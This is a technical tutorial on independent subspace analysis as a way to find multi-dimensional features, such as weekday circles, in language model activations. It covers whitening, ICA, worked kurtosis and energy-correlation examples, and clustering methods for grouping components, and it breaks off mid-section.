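# Independent Subspace Analysis for Finding Multi-Dimensional Features in Neural Activations

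## Features, correlation and independence in neural activations

Independent subspace analysis (ISA) is a statistical method that splits a set of vectors into groups of coordinates that are independent of one another, though coordinates within a group may depend on each other. It came from signal processing as an extension of independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for single independent coordinates. ISA is useful for studying the inside of neural networks because a network sometimes seems to need several dimensions to represent one thing. In the standard example, some language models' internal vectors for the seven days of the week appear to lie around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday, and a circle takes up two dimensions.

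Most tools for reading a network's internals return directions. A direction gives each input one number, how far the input's vector extends along it, which is not enough to represent a circle. Suppose the seven days of the week are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, and we measure their positions along the line through the center and Monday. Monday gets 1, but Tuesday and Sunday both get 0.62, and Wednesday and Saturday both get −0.22. Tilting the line slightly separates the tied values, but days from the two halves of the week are still interleaved. A second direction would fix this, but a method that outputs a long list of single directions doesn't show which two belong together.

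### Activation vectors and features

At each layer, a network computes a list of d numbers for each position in the input text, where d is often in the hundreds or thousands. This list is called the activation vector, and it is a point in d-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in this space, using one or more dimensions. For example, the weekday being discussed could be one feature, and the language of the text could be another.

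Much interpretability work assumes that an activation vector is a linear mixture of features, meaning the sum of one vector per feature, each depending on that feature's current value. The superposition hypothesis adds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. To handle superposition, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. An SAE therefore relies on sparsity, the assumption that few features are active at a time. ISA instead relies on statistical independence, which is easy to confuse with the absence of correlation.

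### Zero correlation is weaker than independence

E[·] denotes the average over the data. Two quantities y₁ and y₂ are uncorrelated if E[y₁y₂] = E[y₁]E[y₂]. They are independent if their joint distribution is the product of their individual distributions, p(y₁, y₂) = p₁(y₁)p₂(y₂), so knowing one does not change the probabilities for the other. Independence implies that E[h₁(y₁)h₂(y₂)] = E[h₁(y₁)]E[h₂(y₂)] for every pair of functions h₁ and h₂ whose averages exist. Zero correlation requires this equality only when h₁ and h₂ are both the identity function.

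*Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) gives a four-point example of two variables that are uncorrelated but dependent. Let (y₁, y₂) be one of the points (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each with probability 1/4. Both averages are zero and the product y₁y₂ is always zero, so the variables are uncorrelated. They are dependent because y₁ = 1 forces y₂ = 0. If they were independent, the average of y₁²y₂² would equal the product of the averages of y₁² and y₂², which is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, but it is 0.

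These four points lie on a circle. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the points become (±1/√2, ±1/√2), with all four combinations of signs equally likely, so the two coordinates are now independent. The correlation is zero both before and after the rotation, so we can't use it to identify the right pair of axes.

### Whitening and the rotation it leaves open

ICA and the usual route to ISA both begin with whitening, a linear change of coordinates after which every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two are correlated. First subtract the mean from every vector. Then compute the covariance matrix C = E[xxᵀ], whose entry in row i and column j is the covariance of coordinates i and j. This matrix factors as C = UDUᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular axes and the diagonal matrix D holds the variances of the data along them. The inverse square root is C^(−1/2) = UD^(−1/2)Uᵀ,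 and the whitened vector is

z = C^(−1/2) x.

The whitened data have covariance C^(−1/2) C C^(−1/2) = I, the identity matrix. Whitening shrinks the long axes of the data cloud and stretches the short ones until the spread is the same in every direction. If the data have no variance along some axis, C^(−1/2) does not exist, and that axis has to be dropped. Axes with very small variance are often dropped too. Hyvärinen and Oja recommend this to reduce noise and overfitting, but the analysis then misses anything a network represents along those axes.

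If Q is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), then QQᵀ = I. The covariance of Qz is therefore Q I Qᵀ = I, so the rotated data are still white. The means, variances and correlations are the same for every Q, so they can't be used to choose between rotations.

Whitening solves half of the problem, as Hyvärinen and Oja put it, in the sense that it roughly halves the number of unknowns in the mixing matrix. Suppose that x = As, where the mixing matrix A is unknown and the coordinates of s, the sources, are uncorrelated with variance 1. Whitening gives z = Ãs with à = C^(−1/2)A, where C is the covariance of x. Since the covariance of z is the identity, ÃÃᵀ = I, so à must be orthogonal. An arbitrary d × d matrix has d² free parameters, while an orthogonal one has d(d − 1)/2. For activation vectors of length 768, whitening reduces the number of unknowns from 589,824 to 294,528.

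In their two-dimensional example, two independent sources, each uniformly distributed with variance 1, fill a square. A mixing matrix with rows (2, 3) and (2, 1) turns the square into a slanted parallelogram, in which the two coordinates have a correlation of about 0.87. Whitening turns the parallelogram back into a square, but rotated by an unknown angle. Principal component analysis, which finds the axes of greatest variance, also leaves the rotation needed to recover the sources undetermined. De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle, in *An introduction to independent component analysis*, describe ICA as the variant that solves this problem, because independence is a strong enough condition to determine the rotation.

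### How ICA chooses the rotation

The ICA model assumes that x = As and that the coordinates of s are mutually independent. The textbook example is two people talking in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, and the task is to recover the voices without knowing the weights.

The solution uses the central limit theorem, by which sums of independent variables tend toward the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. A mixture of two sources is therefore usually closer to Gaussian than the sources themselves. So we look for the unit vector w that makes y = wᵀz, the component of the whitened vector z along w, as far from Gaussian as possible, because that direction should carry a single source.

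A simple measure of distance from the Gaussian is the excess kurtosis, the fourth moment of a standardised variable minus 3:

kurt(y) = E[y⁴] − 3, for y with mean 0 and variance 1.

Excess kurtosis is 0 for a Gaussian, −1.2 for a uniform distribution and −2, the lowest possible value, for a fair coin flip. It is 3 for the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, also works out the value for a variable that is usually zero and otherwise takes the values +a and −a equally often. If such a variable is nonzero on 1% of inputs, its excess kurtosis is 97. By this measure, a rarely active feature can be very far from Gaussian.

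For kurtosis the central limit intuition becomes a short proof. If the sources s₁, …, s_d are independent with variance 1 and the squares of the weights sum to 1, then

kurt(w₁s₁ + … + w_d s_d) = w₁⁴ kurt(s₁) + … + w_d⁴ kurt(s_d).

The fourth powers of the weights sum to at most 1, and to exactly 1 only when one weight is ±1 and the rest are zero. A mixture of two or more sources therefore always has a smaller absolute kurtosis than the most extreme source. In the four-point example, a direction at angle θ to the axes of the two coin flips has excess kurtosis −2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ). This is −2 on the axes and −1 at 45 degrees, where the original coordinates lay. Searching for the largest absolute kurtosis therefore finds the axes of the coin flips, which correlation could not determine.

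This can fail in two ways in principle. If all the sources are Gaussian, the whitened cloud is round, every rotation has the same distribution, and no method can find the original axes. A single Gaussian source among non-Gaussian ones does no harm. The second failure occurs only when using kurtosis. A variable that is zero two thirds of the time and ±a otherwise has an excess kurtosis of exactly 0, even though it is not Gaussian. Forré therefore states the theorems on what ICA can recover in terms of non-Gaussianity, without any condition on the fourth moment.

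Estimation from a finite sample brings a more mundane difficulty, outliers. A value ten standard deviations from the mean enters the fourth moment as 10,000. In a sample of 10,000 vectors, one such value shifts the estimated kurtosis by about 1, close to the whole difference between a Gaussian and a uniform variable. Practitioners therefore often replace the fourth power with a function that grows more slowly. A common choice is G(u) = log cosh u, which is close to u²/2 near zero and close to |u| far out; at u = 10 it is only 9.3. The quantity to maximise, the contrast, is then

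(E[G(y)] − E[G(ν)])²,

where ν is a standard Gaussian variable. There is nothing special about log cosh here. As Hyvärinen, in *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis*, showed, almost any error function can serve to build a contrast.

One may still ask why making each coordinate non-Gaussian should make the coordinates independent of each other. The link runs through information theory. The negentropy J(y) of a variable is the entropy of a Gaussian with the same variance minus the entropy of y; it is zero for a Gaussian and positive for everything else. The mutual information of several variables measures their total dependence and is zero only if they are independent. For uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, Hyvärinen and Oja derive

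mutual information = constant − (J(y₁) + … + J(y_d)),

where the constant is the same for every rotation. The rotation with the greatest total negentropy is thus the one with the least dependence. The log-cosh contrast is a cheap stand-in for negentropy, which is itself hard to estimate because it requires the full distribution of y.

FastICA, the algorithm that Hyvärinen and Oja present for the search, is a short loop on whitened data. With g(u) = tanh u, the derivative of log cosh u, it runs as follows for one component:

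1. Choose a random vector w of length 1.
2. Replace w with E[z g(wᵀz)] − E[g′(wᵀz)] w, using sample averages for the expectations.
3. Rescale w to length 1.
4. Go back to step 2 unless the old and the new w lie along the same line.

At an optimum, the gradient E[z g(wᵀz)] points along w, because otherwise a small turn of w would improve the result. The second term in step 2 comes from Newton's method. It removes the need to choose a step size and makes convergence very fast when the data follow the ICA model. To find many components, one can run the loop repeatedly and subtract from each new w its projection onto the vectors already found, or update all the vectors together and make them perpendicular after each round, so that no component has priority.

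Even a perfect run leaves the order of the sources arbitrary, and a source can change its sign or scale if the matching column of A changes to compensate. These ambiguities are mostly harmless. FastICA is a problem for the weekday circle because it returns single directions whether or not the data consist of independent coordinates. Hyvärinen and Oja note that when the model fails, the output is still a set of directions in which the data look markedly non-Gaussian. These directions can be useful, but they need not be independent of each other.

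### Independent blocks

ISA keeps the equation of ICA and relaxes the requirement on the sources. The model is again

x = As,

but s now consists of M blocks, s = (s¹, s², …, s^M), where the superscripts are labels and not powers. A block is a group of coordinates that is independent of all the other groups, so that p(s) = p₁(s¹) p₂(s²) ⋯ p_M(s^M). Inside a block the coordinates may depend on each other in any way at all. If every block has a single coordinate, the model is ordinary ICA. In the weekday case one would hope for a block of two coordinates that holds the circle, with the rest of the activation vector in other blocks.

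Jean-François Cardoso proposed independent subspace analysis under another name in *Multidimensional independent component analysis* (Cardoso, 1998). He showed that ordinary ICA has a unique answer when described by one-dimensional subspaces, then allowed the subspaces to have more dimensions. In his example, an electrocardiogram that recorded the heartbeats of a mother and her fetus, the mother's signal took up two dimensions and the fetus's one. Aapo Hyvärinen and Patrik Hoyer applied the idea to images in 2000, and their work made the name independent subspace analysis familiar. The older name stayed in use, for instance in *Second-Order Multidimensional Independent Component Analysis* (Lahat, 2012), a doctoral thesis that Cardoso co-supervised.

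Cardoso's emphasis on subspaces matters in practice because the axes inside a block are arbitrary. Let A_m be the columns of A that belong to block m, and let B be any invertible matrix of the block's size. Then A_m s^m = (A_m B⁻¹)(B s^m), and the new block B s^m is just as independent of the others as the old one. The data can at best determine the subspace that the columns of A_m span. For a weekday circle, this subspace is a plane, and no pair of axes in it is preferred.

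The model also makes two assumptions that may not hold in a language model. First, A is a square matrix, so the blocks together have exactly as many coordinates as the activation vector, whereas under superposition there are more features than coordinates. Second, the blocks must be independent in the text that the activations come from, but a mention of Saturday surely makes some subjects more likely than others.

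A decomposition into independent blocks always exists, since a single block with all d coordinates trivially fits any data. The aim is to find irreducible blocks, which no linear change of coordinates can split into smaller independent ones. A block can look two-dimensional and still be reducible. The four points in the earlier example lie on a circle, but a 45-degree rotation splits them into two independent coin flips.

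## A circular feature worked through by hand

A circle is the simplest feature that needs two dimensions, and we can calculate exactly what ICA does with it. Excess kurtosis is one of the measures ICA can use to choose its directions. The usual way of doing ISA then groups those directions by their energy correlation. The energy of a component is the square of its value, and the energy correlation of two components is the ordinary correlation between their energies. The calculations below are the author's own unless a source is named.

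### A circle that is always active

Let θ be an angle that is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 2π, and let

y₁ = √2 cos θ, y₂ = √2 sin θ.

Both coordinates have mean zero, and the radius √2 gives each a variance of 1 because cos²θ and sin²θ both average 1/2. The product y₁y₂ equals sin 2θ, which also averages to zero, so the coordinates are uncorrelated and the data are already white. The coordinates are still strongly dependent, because y₁² + y₂² is always 2, so y₁ determines y₂ up to its sign.

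The component along a direction at angle φ is y₁ cos φ + y₂ sin φ = √2 cos(θ − φ). If θ is uniform, so is θ − φ, and the component has the same distribution whatever φ is. Every measure of non-Gaussianity, including kurtosis, therefore has the same value in every direction in the plane. *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, by Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, uses this symmetry for spherically symmetric distributions in any number of dimensions.

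To get the fourth moments, write the energies as y₁² = 1 + cos 2θ and y₂² = 1 − cos 2θ. The average of cos² 2θ is 1/2, so

E[y₁⁴] = 1 + 1/2 = 3/2,
E[y₁²y₂²] = 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

The excess kurtosis is 3/2 − 3 = −1.5, between the values for the uniform distribution (−1.2) and the coin flip (−2). The energy covariance is E[y₁²y₂²] − 1 = −1/2. Each energy has variance E[y₁⁴] − 1 = 1/2, and dividing the covariance by this gives an energy correlation of −1, so when one coordinate's energy increases, the other's decreases by the same amount.

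### A circle that is usually off

Most text is not about weekdays. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, who found circles of weekdays in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, set a feature to zero on every input outside its domain. So suppose that our circle is active with probability p, independently of θ, and that both coordinates are zero otherwise. To keep the variance at 1, the active points now have to lie on a larger circle, of radius √(2/p). The averages of cos⁴θ and cos²θ sin²θ are 3/8 and 1/8, which gives

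E[y₁⁴] = p × (2/p)² × 3/8 = 3/(2p),
E[y₁²y₂²] = p × (2/p)² × 1/8 = 1/(2p).

From these we get

excess kurtosis = 3/(2p) − 3,
energy covariance = 1/(2p) − 1,
energy correlation = (1/(2p) − 1) / (3/(2p) − 1) = (1 − 2p)/(3 − 2p).

| Probability of being active, p | Excess kurtosis | Energy covariance | Energy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 4 | 0.29 |
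| 0.01 | 147 | 49 | 0.33 |

Two opposing effects determine the sign of the energy correlation. While the feature is active, one coordinate's energy rises as the other's falls when a point moves around the circle, which lowers the correlation. But the coordinates also switch on and off together, which raises it. The first effect is larger when p is above 0.5, so the correlation is negative there and positive below 0.5. A grouping procedure that uses only positive correlations would therefore miss a circle that is active on most inputs.

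For rare features, the energy correlation approaches 1/3, which is the ratio of 1/8 to 3/8. It cannot go higher for any perfectly round two-dimensional block, even if the radius varies from input to input. A correlation of 0.3 is therefore close to the maximum, and a cutoff of 0.5 would reject every rare circle, even though it might seem reasonable. The energy covariance has no such ceiling, but it depends so heavily on p that its size is a poor measure of how strongly two coordinates depend on each other.

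Neither number identifies a circle by itself. In *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024) calculated E[y₁²y₂²] for pairs of ICA components of word embeddings, which are vectors that each stand for one word. A pair whose top words concern DNA and acids had a value of 2.323. A circle active on 21.5% of inputs would have the same value, but this pair's value comes largely from words such as "ribose" that score highly on both components. High kurtosis is just as ambiguous. *ICA Lens* (2026) found that ICA directions in three families of language models had much higher excess kurtosis than random or SAE directions. Rare features would produce this pattern whether they were lines or circles. At p = 0.01, a line feature that takes only the values +a, −a and zero has an excess kurtosis of 97, compared with 147 for one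 coordinate of a circle.

### The blind spot at p = 0.5

At p = 0.5 the excess kurtosis and the energy correlation are both zero. For any round two-dimensional block, E[y₁⁴] is three times E[y₁²y₂²], so the excess kurtosis is three times the energy covariance, and one is zero whenever the other is.

The coordinates are still dependent. Both are zero on half of all inputs, whereas two independent coordinates that are each zero half the time would both be zero on only a quarter. But a method based on fourth moments cannot distinguish this circle from two independent Gaussian variables. Values of p near 0.5 are also a problem, because the energy correlation is only 0.09 at p = 0.4 and −0.11 at p = 0.6, and sampling noise could easily hide either in a small sample.

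This can happen even though few features are active on half of ordinary text, because p depends on the data as well as on the network. If a researcher collects activation vectors only from prompts about weekdays, p is 1. If she then adds an equal number of unrelated prompts for comparison, p becomes 0.5 and the circle disappears from both statistics.

Other statistics can still detect the dependence. For instance, the correlation between the absolute values |y₁| and |y₂| is 0.39 at p = 0.5, but it falls to zero at p = π/4, or about 0.79. The log-cosh contrast that FastICA often uses in place of kurtosis vanishes near p = 0.59, where the average of log cosh y matches that of a Gaussian. Checking for dependence with two different statistics is therefore safer than looking for one that always works.

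The blind spots also move if the feature varies in strength. If the radius is uniformly distributed between zero and some maximum whenever the feature is active, the excess kurtosis becomes 2.7/p − 3, which is zero at p = 0.9.

### Two circles mixed together

Now take two independent circles, the first active on 10% of inputs and the second on 20%. An unknown 4 × 4 matrix mixes their four coordinates, and we whiten the result, which leaves only a rotation to find. Let w be a unit vector in the whitened space, written in terms of the original coordinates, with parts w₁ and w₂ in the planes of the two circles. The component along w is the sum of two independent terms, w₁ᵀs¹ and w₂ᵀs².

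The kurtosis of a variable v with mean zero and any variance is kurt(v) = E[v⁴] − 3(E[v²])². Hyvärinen and Oja's *One-unit Learning Rules for Independent Component Analysis* uses two rules for this quantity. Multiplying v by a number a multiplies kurt(v) by a⁴, and the kurtosis of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their kurtoses. The second rule holds because E[(u + v)⁴] and 3(E[(u + v)²])² both contain the cross term 6E[u²]E[v²] when expanded, so it cancels in the subtraction.

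Inside a round block every direction has the same kurtosis, which we can call κ_k for block k. The term w_kᵀs^k is a component of this kind multiplied by the length ‖w_k‖. So

kurt(wᵀs) = ‖w₁‖⁴ κ₁ + ‖w₂‖⁴ κ₂,

and with more blocks the sum simply has more terms. This is the formula for one-dimensional sources with the weights replaced by lengths. If a block were not round, κ_k would depend on the direction of w_k inside it.

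For our circles, κ₁ = 12 and κ₂ = 4.5. Let t = ‖w₁‖² be the share of w's squared length that lies in the first plane. The kurtosis is then 12t² + 4.5(1 − t)². It is 12 if w lies entirely in the first plane, 4.5 if it lies entirely in the second, and 3 + 1.125 = 4.125 for an even split. Its minimum is about 3.27, at t = 3/11. From there it rises steadily until w reaches either plane, so a search that increases kurtosis from a mixed direction ends in the plane of one of the circles.

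We can follow the search step by step. With kurtosis as the contrast, FastICA replaces w with E[z(wᵀz)³] − 3w before rescaling it. For round blocks, the new w has the parts

κ₁‖w₁‖² w₁ and κ₂‖w₂‖² w₂.

Each step therefore changes the lengths of the two parts but not their directions, apart from a possible change of sign. If the two parts start with equal lengths, the first step multiplies w₁ by 6 and w₂ by 2.25. After rescaling, about 12% of the squared length is still in the second plane. This falls to 0.04% after the second step and to less than one part in a hundred billion after the third. Hyvärinen and Oja report this very fast convergence and say that 5 to 10 iterations are usually enough.

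The angle inside the plane never changes, so the final angle is that of the random starting vector. The starting vector also determines which plane the search finds. If less than 3/11 of its squared length lies in the first plane, the search ends in the second. Two runs that end in the same plane will generally find different directions in it. The same holds for log cosh and other contrasts, because a round block is symmetric about the line through w_k, so nothing can push w_k to one side. With real samples, random irregularities in the data break the symmetry slightly and may determine the angle instead, but this doesn't make the angle more meaningful.

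After the first direction, ICA looks for others at right angles to it. It ends up with two perpendicular directions in each plane, which we can number so that y₁ and y₂ belong to the first circle and y₃ and y₄ to the second. Their energy correlations are:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **y₁** | 1 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| **y₂** | 0.29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **y₃** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.23 |
| **y₄** | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 1 |

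The nonzero off-diagonal entries link y₁ with y₂ and y₃ with y₄, so the blocks are {y₁, y₂} and {y₃, y₄}. ICA would return the components in an arbitrary order, so a grouping step has to find the reordering that puts the components of each block next to each other. The arbitrary angles don't affect the grouping here, because rotating y₁ and y₂ within their plane leaves every entry of the table unchanged. In a sample of n vectors, the zeros would become random values of about 1/√n, which for 10,000 vectors is 0.01, far below 0.23.

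For these circles, ICA followed by grouping recovers both planes, even though ICA assumes one-dimensional sources. Szabó and colleagues prove a general theorem of this kind for continuous variables, under conditions that round blocks satisfy.

Suppose we move the second circle into the blind spot by setting p = 0.5, so that κ₂ = 0. The kurtosis of a mixture is now 12t², and ICA still finds the first plane. The second plane is what remains, so it is also correct. However, the energy correlation of y₃ and y₄ is zero, so the grouping step splits that plane into two one-dimensional features. If both circles have p = 0.5, the kurtosis is zero in every direction and gives the search no basis for choosing one.

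### Circles that are never active together

The example depends on the two circles switching on and off independently. Engels and colleagues tested their own method, which clusters SAE directions, on synthetic data without this property. Each data point lay on one of two circles in perpendicular planes, chosen with equal probability, so one circle was active exactly when the other was not.

Working out the fourth moment for these data gives

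kurt(wᵀs) = −6 ‖w₁‖² ‖w₂‖².

Excess kurtosis is zero for directions inside either plane and −1.5 for directions split evenly between the two. A search for the largest absolute excess kurtosis therefore settles on directions that mix the circles equally. For example, the component (y₁ + y₃)/√2 equals √2 cos θ whichever circle is active, so it behaves like a coordinate of a single circle that is always active.

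Grouping by energy would not undo the mixture. Suppose ICA returns (y₁ + y₃)/√2, (y₁ − y₃)/√2, (y₂ + y₄)/√2 and (y₂ − y₄)/√2. The first two always have equal energies, so their energy correlation is 1. Each has an energy correlation of −1 with each of the last two. All four components therefore fall into one block. This is the right answer under ISA's definition, because whether one circle is active determines whether the other is. A researcher who wants to separate the two circles needs a criterion other than independence. The SAE method, which relies on sparsity, recovered both almost exactly.

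### Seven days instead of a full circle

There are only seven weekdays, so seven equally spaced points on the circle are a more realistic model than the continuous circle. If the days are equally frequent, all the numbers so far stay the same. *The spanning number and the independence number of a subset* (2024) states that the corners of a regular polygon with n sides have the same averages as the full circle, for all polynomials up to degree t, exactly when n ≥ t + 1. Seven points therefore match the circle up to degree six, and kurtosis and energy correlation depend only on averages of polynomials up to degree four.

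*Additive Combinatorics in Groups and Geometric Combinatorics on Spheres* (2022) contains a short proof. We write the n corners as complex numbers of length 1. On the circle, every polynomial of degree t is a sum of waves cos kθ and sin kθ with k at most t. Averaging such a wave over the corners means adding up their k-th powers, which cancel unless k is a multiple of n. For the heptagon, the first wave that does not cancel is k = 7. For a square it is k = 4, which is why we could use kurtosis to find preferred axes in the four-point example.

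A contrast such as log cosh is not a polynomial, so in principle its value can differ between directions in the heptagon. The difference is tiny because log cosh has the same value at y and −y, which removes all the waves with odd k, and the first remaining multiple of seven is 14. In practice, sampling noise will probably determine the angle.

Unequal frequencies matter more. Suppose that 1% of inputs mention a day of the week, and that Saturday and Sunday each come up twice as often as any other day. The variance is then larger along the line from the center to the midpoint between Saturday and Sunday (the weekend line) than at right angles to it. Whitening equalizes the variance by stretching the heptagon, which ends up about 15% longer across the weekend line than along it. The excess kurtosis is then about 132 along the line and 158 across it, whereas equal frequencies would give 147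 in every direction.

ICA thus has a preferred pair of axes, but they reflect how often people write about each day, not how the network arranges the days. The axes would turn if the mix of text changed. The plane stays the same, and the energy correlation rises only to about 0.36, slightly above the ceiling of 1/3 for perfectly round blocks. Something similar may happen in Mistral 7B, where Engels and colleagues found a representation of "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, which adds points on that side of the circle.

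### When the circle becomes a cone

So far the active points have been centered on zero, where inactive inputs lie, but real features need not be arranged this way. When Engels and colleagues examined the largest axes of variation in their clusters, the first was usually an "intensity" direction, and the circle appeared in the second and third. They suggest thinking of the whole shape as a cone, with inactive inputs at the tip and inputs on which the feature is fully active around the rim.

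In the simplest version, an active input has a fixed height along a third axis as well as its position on the circle. Subtracting the overall mean does not flatten the shape, since it moves the tip and the rim together. After whitening, the height becomes

y₀ = (g − p)/√(p(1 − p)),

where g is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if not. This third coordinate is uncorrelated with y₁ and y₂, but it reveals whether the feature is active and therefore whether they are zero. The block now has three dimensions.

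The energy covariance of y₀ and y₁ is 1/p − 2, twice that of y₁ and y₂. For p below 0.5, their energy correlation is √(2(1 − p)/(3 − 2p)). At p = 0.1 this is 0.80, compared with 0.29 between the two coordinates of the circle. At p = 0.5 the energy of y₀ is constant, so its covariance with the other energies is zero, and energy correlations still don't reveal the dependence even with the third dimension included.

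It would be convenient if ICA returned the height as one component and two directions in the plane of the circle as the others. It doesn't. Let c be the weight of y₀ in a direction, and let the rest of the direction lie in the plane of the circle. For p = 0.1 the excess kurtosis is

5.1c⁴ + 48c²(1 − c²) + 12(1 − c²)².

This is 5.1 along the height axis and 12 in the plane, but it reaches 16.7 about 51 degrees from the height axis, in a direction that leans toward one part of the rim. A version of ICA that updates all components together would choose three perpendicular directions to maximise their total kurtosis. These directions lean equally far from the axis and are spaced 120 degrees apart around it. For a weekday cone, each component would respond most strongly to its own third of the week, and where the thirds begin would be arbitrary. Someone inspecting the components one at a time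 might take them for three separate features, each for a few neighboring days.

The energies of the three components are still correlated. At p = 0.1, each pair has an energy correlation of 0.17, so a grouping step with enough data could recover the three-dimensional block. But a threshold chosen for flat circles, such as 0.2, would leave all three components ungrouped.

Engels and colleagues would count the same feature as two-dimensional, because their definition covers only inputs on which the feature is active. On those inputs the height is constant, and a constant is independent of everything, so the height can be separated from the circle. ISA also uses the inactive inputs, which lie at the tip, so it cannot separate the height. If the feature's strength varies while it is active, the height and radius grow together, and the cone needs three dimensions under both definitions.

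## ICA followed by grouping and when it is guaranteed

For the two mixed circles, ICA found directions inside each plane, and the energy correlations then showed which directions belonged together. Cardoso suspected from numerical experiments that this two-step method solves ISA much more generally. Szabó and colleagues note that in earlier computer studies, algorithms built for ISA did no better than plain ICA followed by a search for the right grouping, and sometimes did worse. In 2006 they proved that the two-step method works under certain conditions.

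### The procedure step by step

The input is a set of n activation vectors x, each of length d.

1. Subtract the mean vector μ from every x.
2. Drop axes that carry almost no variance. Factor the covariance matrix as C = UDUᵀ and keep the k axes with the largest variances, that is, k columns U_k of U and the matching part D_k of D.
3. Whiten: z = D_k^(−1/2) U_kᵀ (x − μ).
4. Run ICA on z. This gives an orthogonal k × k matrix W and the components y = Wz.
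5. For every pair of components, compute the energy correlation r_ij = (E[y_i²y_j²] − 1) / √((E[y_i⁴] − 1)(E[y_j⁴] − 1)).
6. Cluster the components, using |r_ij| as the similarity of i and j. Each cluster is a candidate block.
7. Test on fresh data whether the blocks are independent of each other, and merge those that are not.
8. Compute A = U_k D_k^(1/2) Wᵀ. The columns of A that belong to a block span its subspace in activation space.

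The whitening in step 3 differs from the earlier C^(−1/2)x only by a rotation, which doesn't matter because ICA computes its own rotation afterward. It also lets us drop axes in the same multiplication. In step 5, a component that takes only the values +1 and −1 has constant energy, so the correlation formula gives 0/0. We can set its correlations to zero and leave it to the later test.

Step 8 is easy to get wrong because the columns of A and the rows of W D_k^(−1/2) U_kᵀ generally point in different directions. Researchers need the rows to measure a feature, because they compute the block's coordinates, and the columns to change it, because they show how the block moves the activation vector. In the earlier example, where the mixing matrix has rows (2, 3) and (2, 1), the first source moves the data along its column, (2, 2). The row that recovers this source is (−0.25, 0.75), which is 63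 degrees away from that column. This row has to be perpendicular to the second source's column, (3, 1), to ignore that source.

For the same reason, we should compute a block's part of x as A_m y^m, where A_m holds the block's columns and y^m its coordinates, rather than by projecting x orthogonally onto the block's subspace. The subspaces are orthogonal after whitening but usually not in activation space, so an orthogonal projection would pick up parts of other blocks. The terms A_m y^m add up to x − μ, apart from whatever step 2 removed.

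### Grouping when the block sizes are known

If we know the block sizes, grouping is a search over ways to divide up the components. We can't try them all, because even 100 components can be split into pairs in about 3 × 10⁷⁸ ways. *Real and Complex Independent Subspace Analysis by Generalized Variance* (Szabó and Lőrincz, 2006) uses a greedy search instead. It starts from an arbitrary division, swaps two components in different blocks whenever this lowers the dependence between blocks, and stops when a full sweep over the pairs of components finds no such swap. In the paper's simulations, this took between two and six sweeps.

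A greedy search can get stuck. In *Undercomplete Blind Subspace Deconvolution*, Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz found that it is often good enough, but they add that it is easy to construct examples where it fails and only a global search, which needs more computation, works.

### Grouping when the block sizes are unknown

Nobody knows in advance how many dimensions each feature of a language model has, so the grouping step also has to find the size of each block. The simplest way is to build a graph with one node per component, link two nodes if |r_ij| exceeds a cutoff, and take each connected piece as a block. The block sizes depend on the cutoff, which has to be below 1/3 to find rare circles and lower still for cones.

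A low cutoff can create false links when features are rare. Suppose 768 components are independent of each other, each nonzero on one input in a thousand and always equally strong when active. In a sample of 10,000 vectors, each is active about ten times. In about 1% of pairs, both components are active on the same input by chance, and one such coincidence is enough for an energy correlation of about 0.1. A cutoff of 0.09 therefore gives about 2,900 false links among the 294,528 pairs, nearly eight per component, which joins almost all the components into one block. A cutoff of 0.15 requires two coincidences and leaves only about 15 false links. More data also helps. With 100,000 vectors, a correlation of 0.1 requires about ten coincidences, while the expected number per pair is 0.1.

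Hierarchical clustering makes the choice of cutoff less delicate. It starts with every component on its own and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters, which produces a tree. The tree shows how far we can move the cutoff before a given block changes. If we define the similarity of two clusters as that of their most similar members, cutting the tree at some level gives exactly the connected pieces from before. If we instead average over all pairs of members, one false link has little effect. For example, a single correlation of 0.1 between two clusters of four, with zeros elsewhere, averages out to 0.006. But averaging may split a true block in which the first coordinate depends on the second and the second on the third, while the first hardly depends on the third. Szabó and colleagues recommend hierarchical or tree-structured clustering because thresholding is so sensitive to the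 cutoff.

Spectral clustering uses the whole graph at once. In *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information*, Póczos, Szabó and colleagues weight each link by the estimated dependence between the two components and divide the graph with a variant of the normalized cut. For each cluster, this method computes the total weight of the links that leave it, divided by the total weight of all links attached to its members, and looks for a division in which the sum of these ratios is small. The eigenvectors of a matrix built from the weights give an approximate solution. In a simulation, the procedure recovered ten blocks of two to five coordinates without being given the block sizes.

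We still have to choose the number of clusters. In an ideal graph with no links between blocks, the graph Laplacian has one zero eigenvalue per block. With real data, we look for a gap between the small eigenvalues and the rest, but the gap may not be clear. When Póczos and colleagues analysed pictures of faces, they simply searched for four subspaces, which corresponded mostly to the mouth, the eyebrows, the profile and the eyes.

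The normalized cut also works badly for one-dimensional features. If a cluster contains a single component, all its links go to other clusters, so its ratio is 1, the worst possible value, even if the links are only noise. If most features are one-dimensional, it is better to set aside components with no notable dependence on others before making the cut.

All these methods need the absolute values or squares of the energy correlations. Otherwise, a clustering program would treat the −1 of an always-active circle as extreme dissimilarity, and positive and negative values could cancel in an average. Szabó and Lőrincz avoid these problems because their measure squares every covariance. However, noise no longer averages to zero once the values are all positive. For independent components, |r_ij| is about 0.8/√n on average, or 0.008 for 10,000 vectors, and this can add up when we compare large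 clusters. We can instead use r_ij² and subtract its expected value under independence, about 1/n.

### Stronger measures of dependence

We can also correlate functions of the components other than their squares. In joint decorrelation, the method that Szabó and Lőrincz use, the cost of a grouping is

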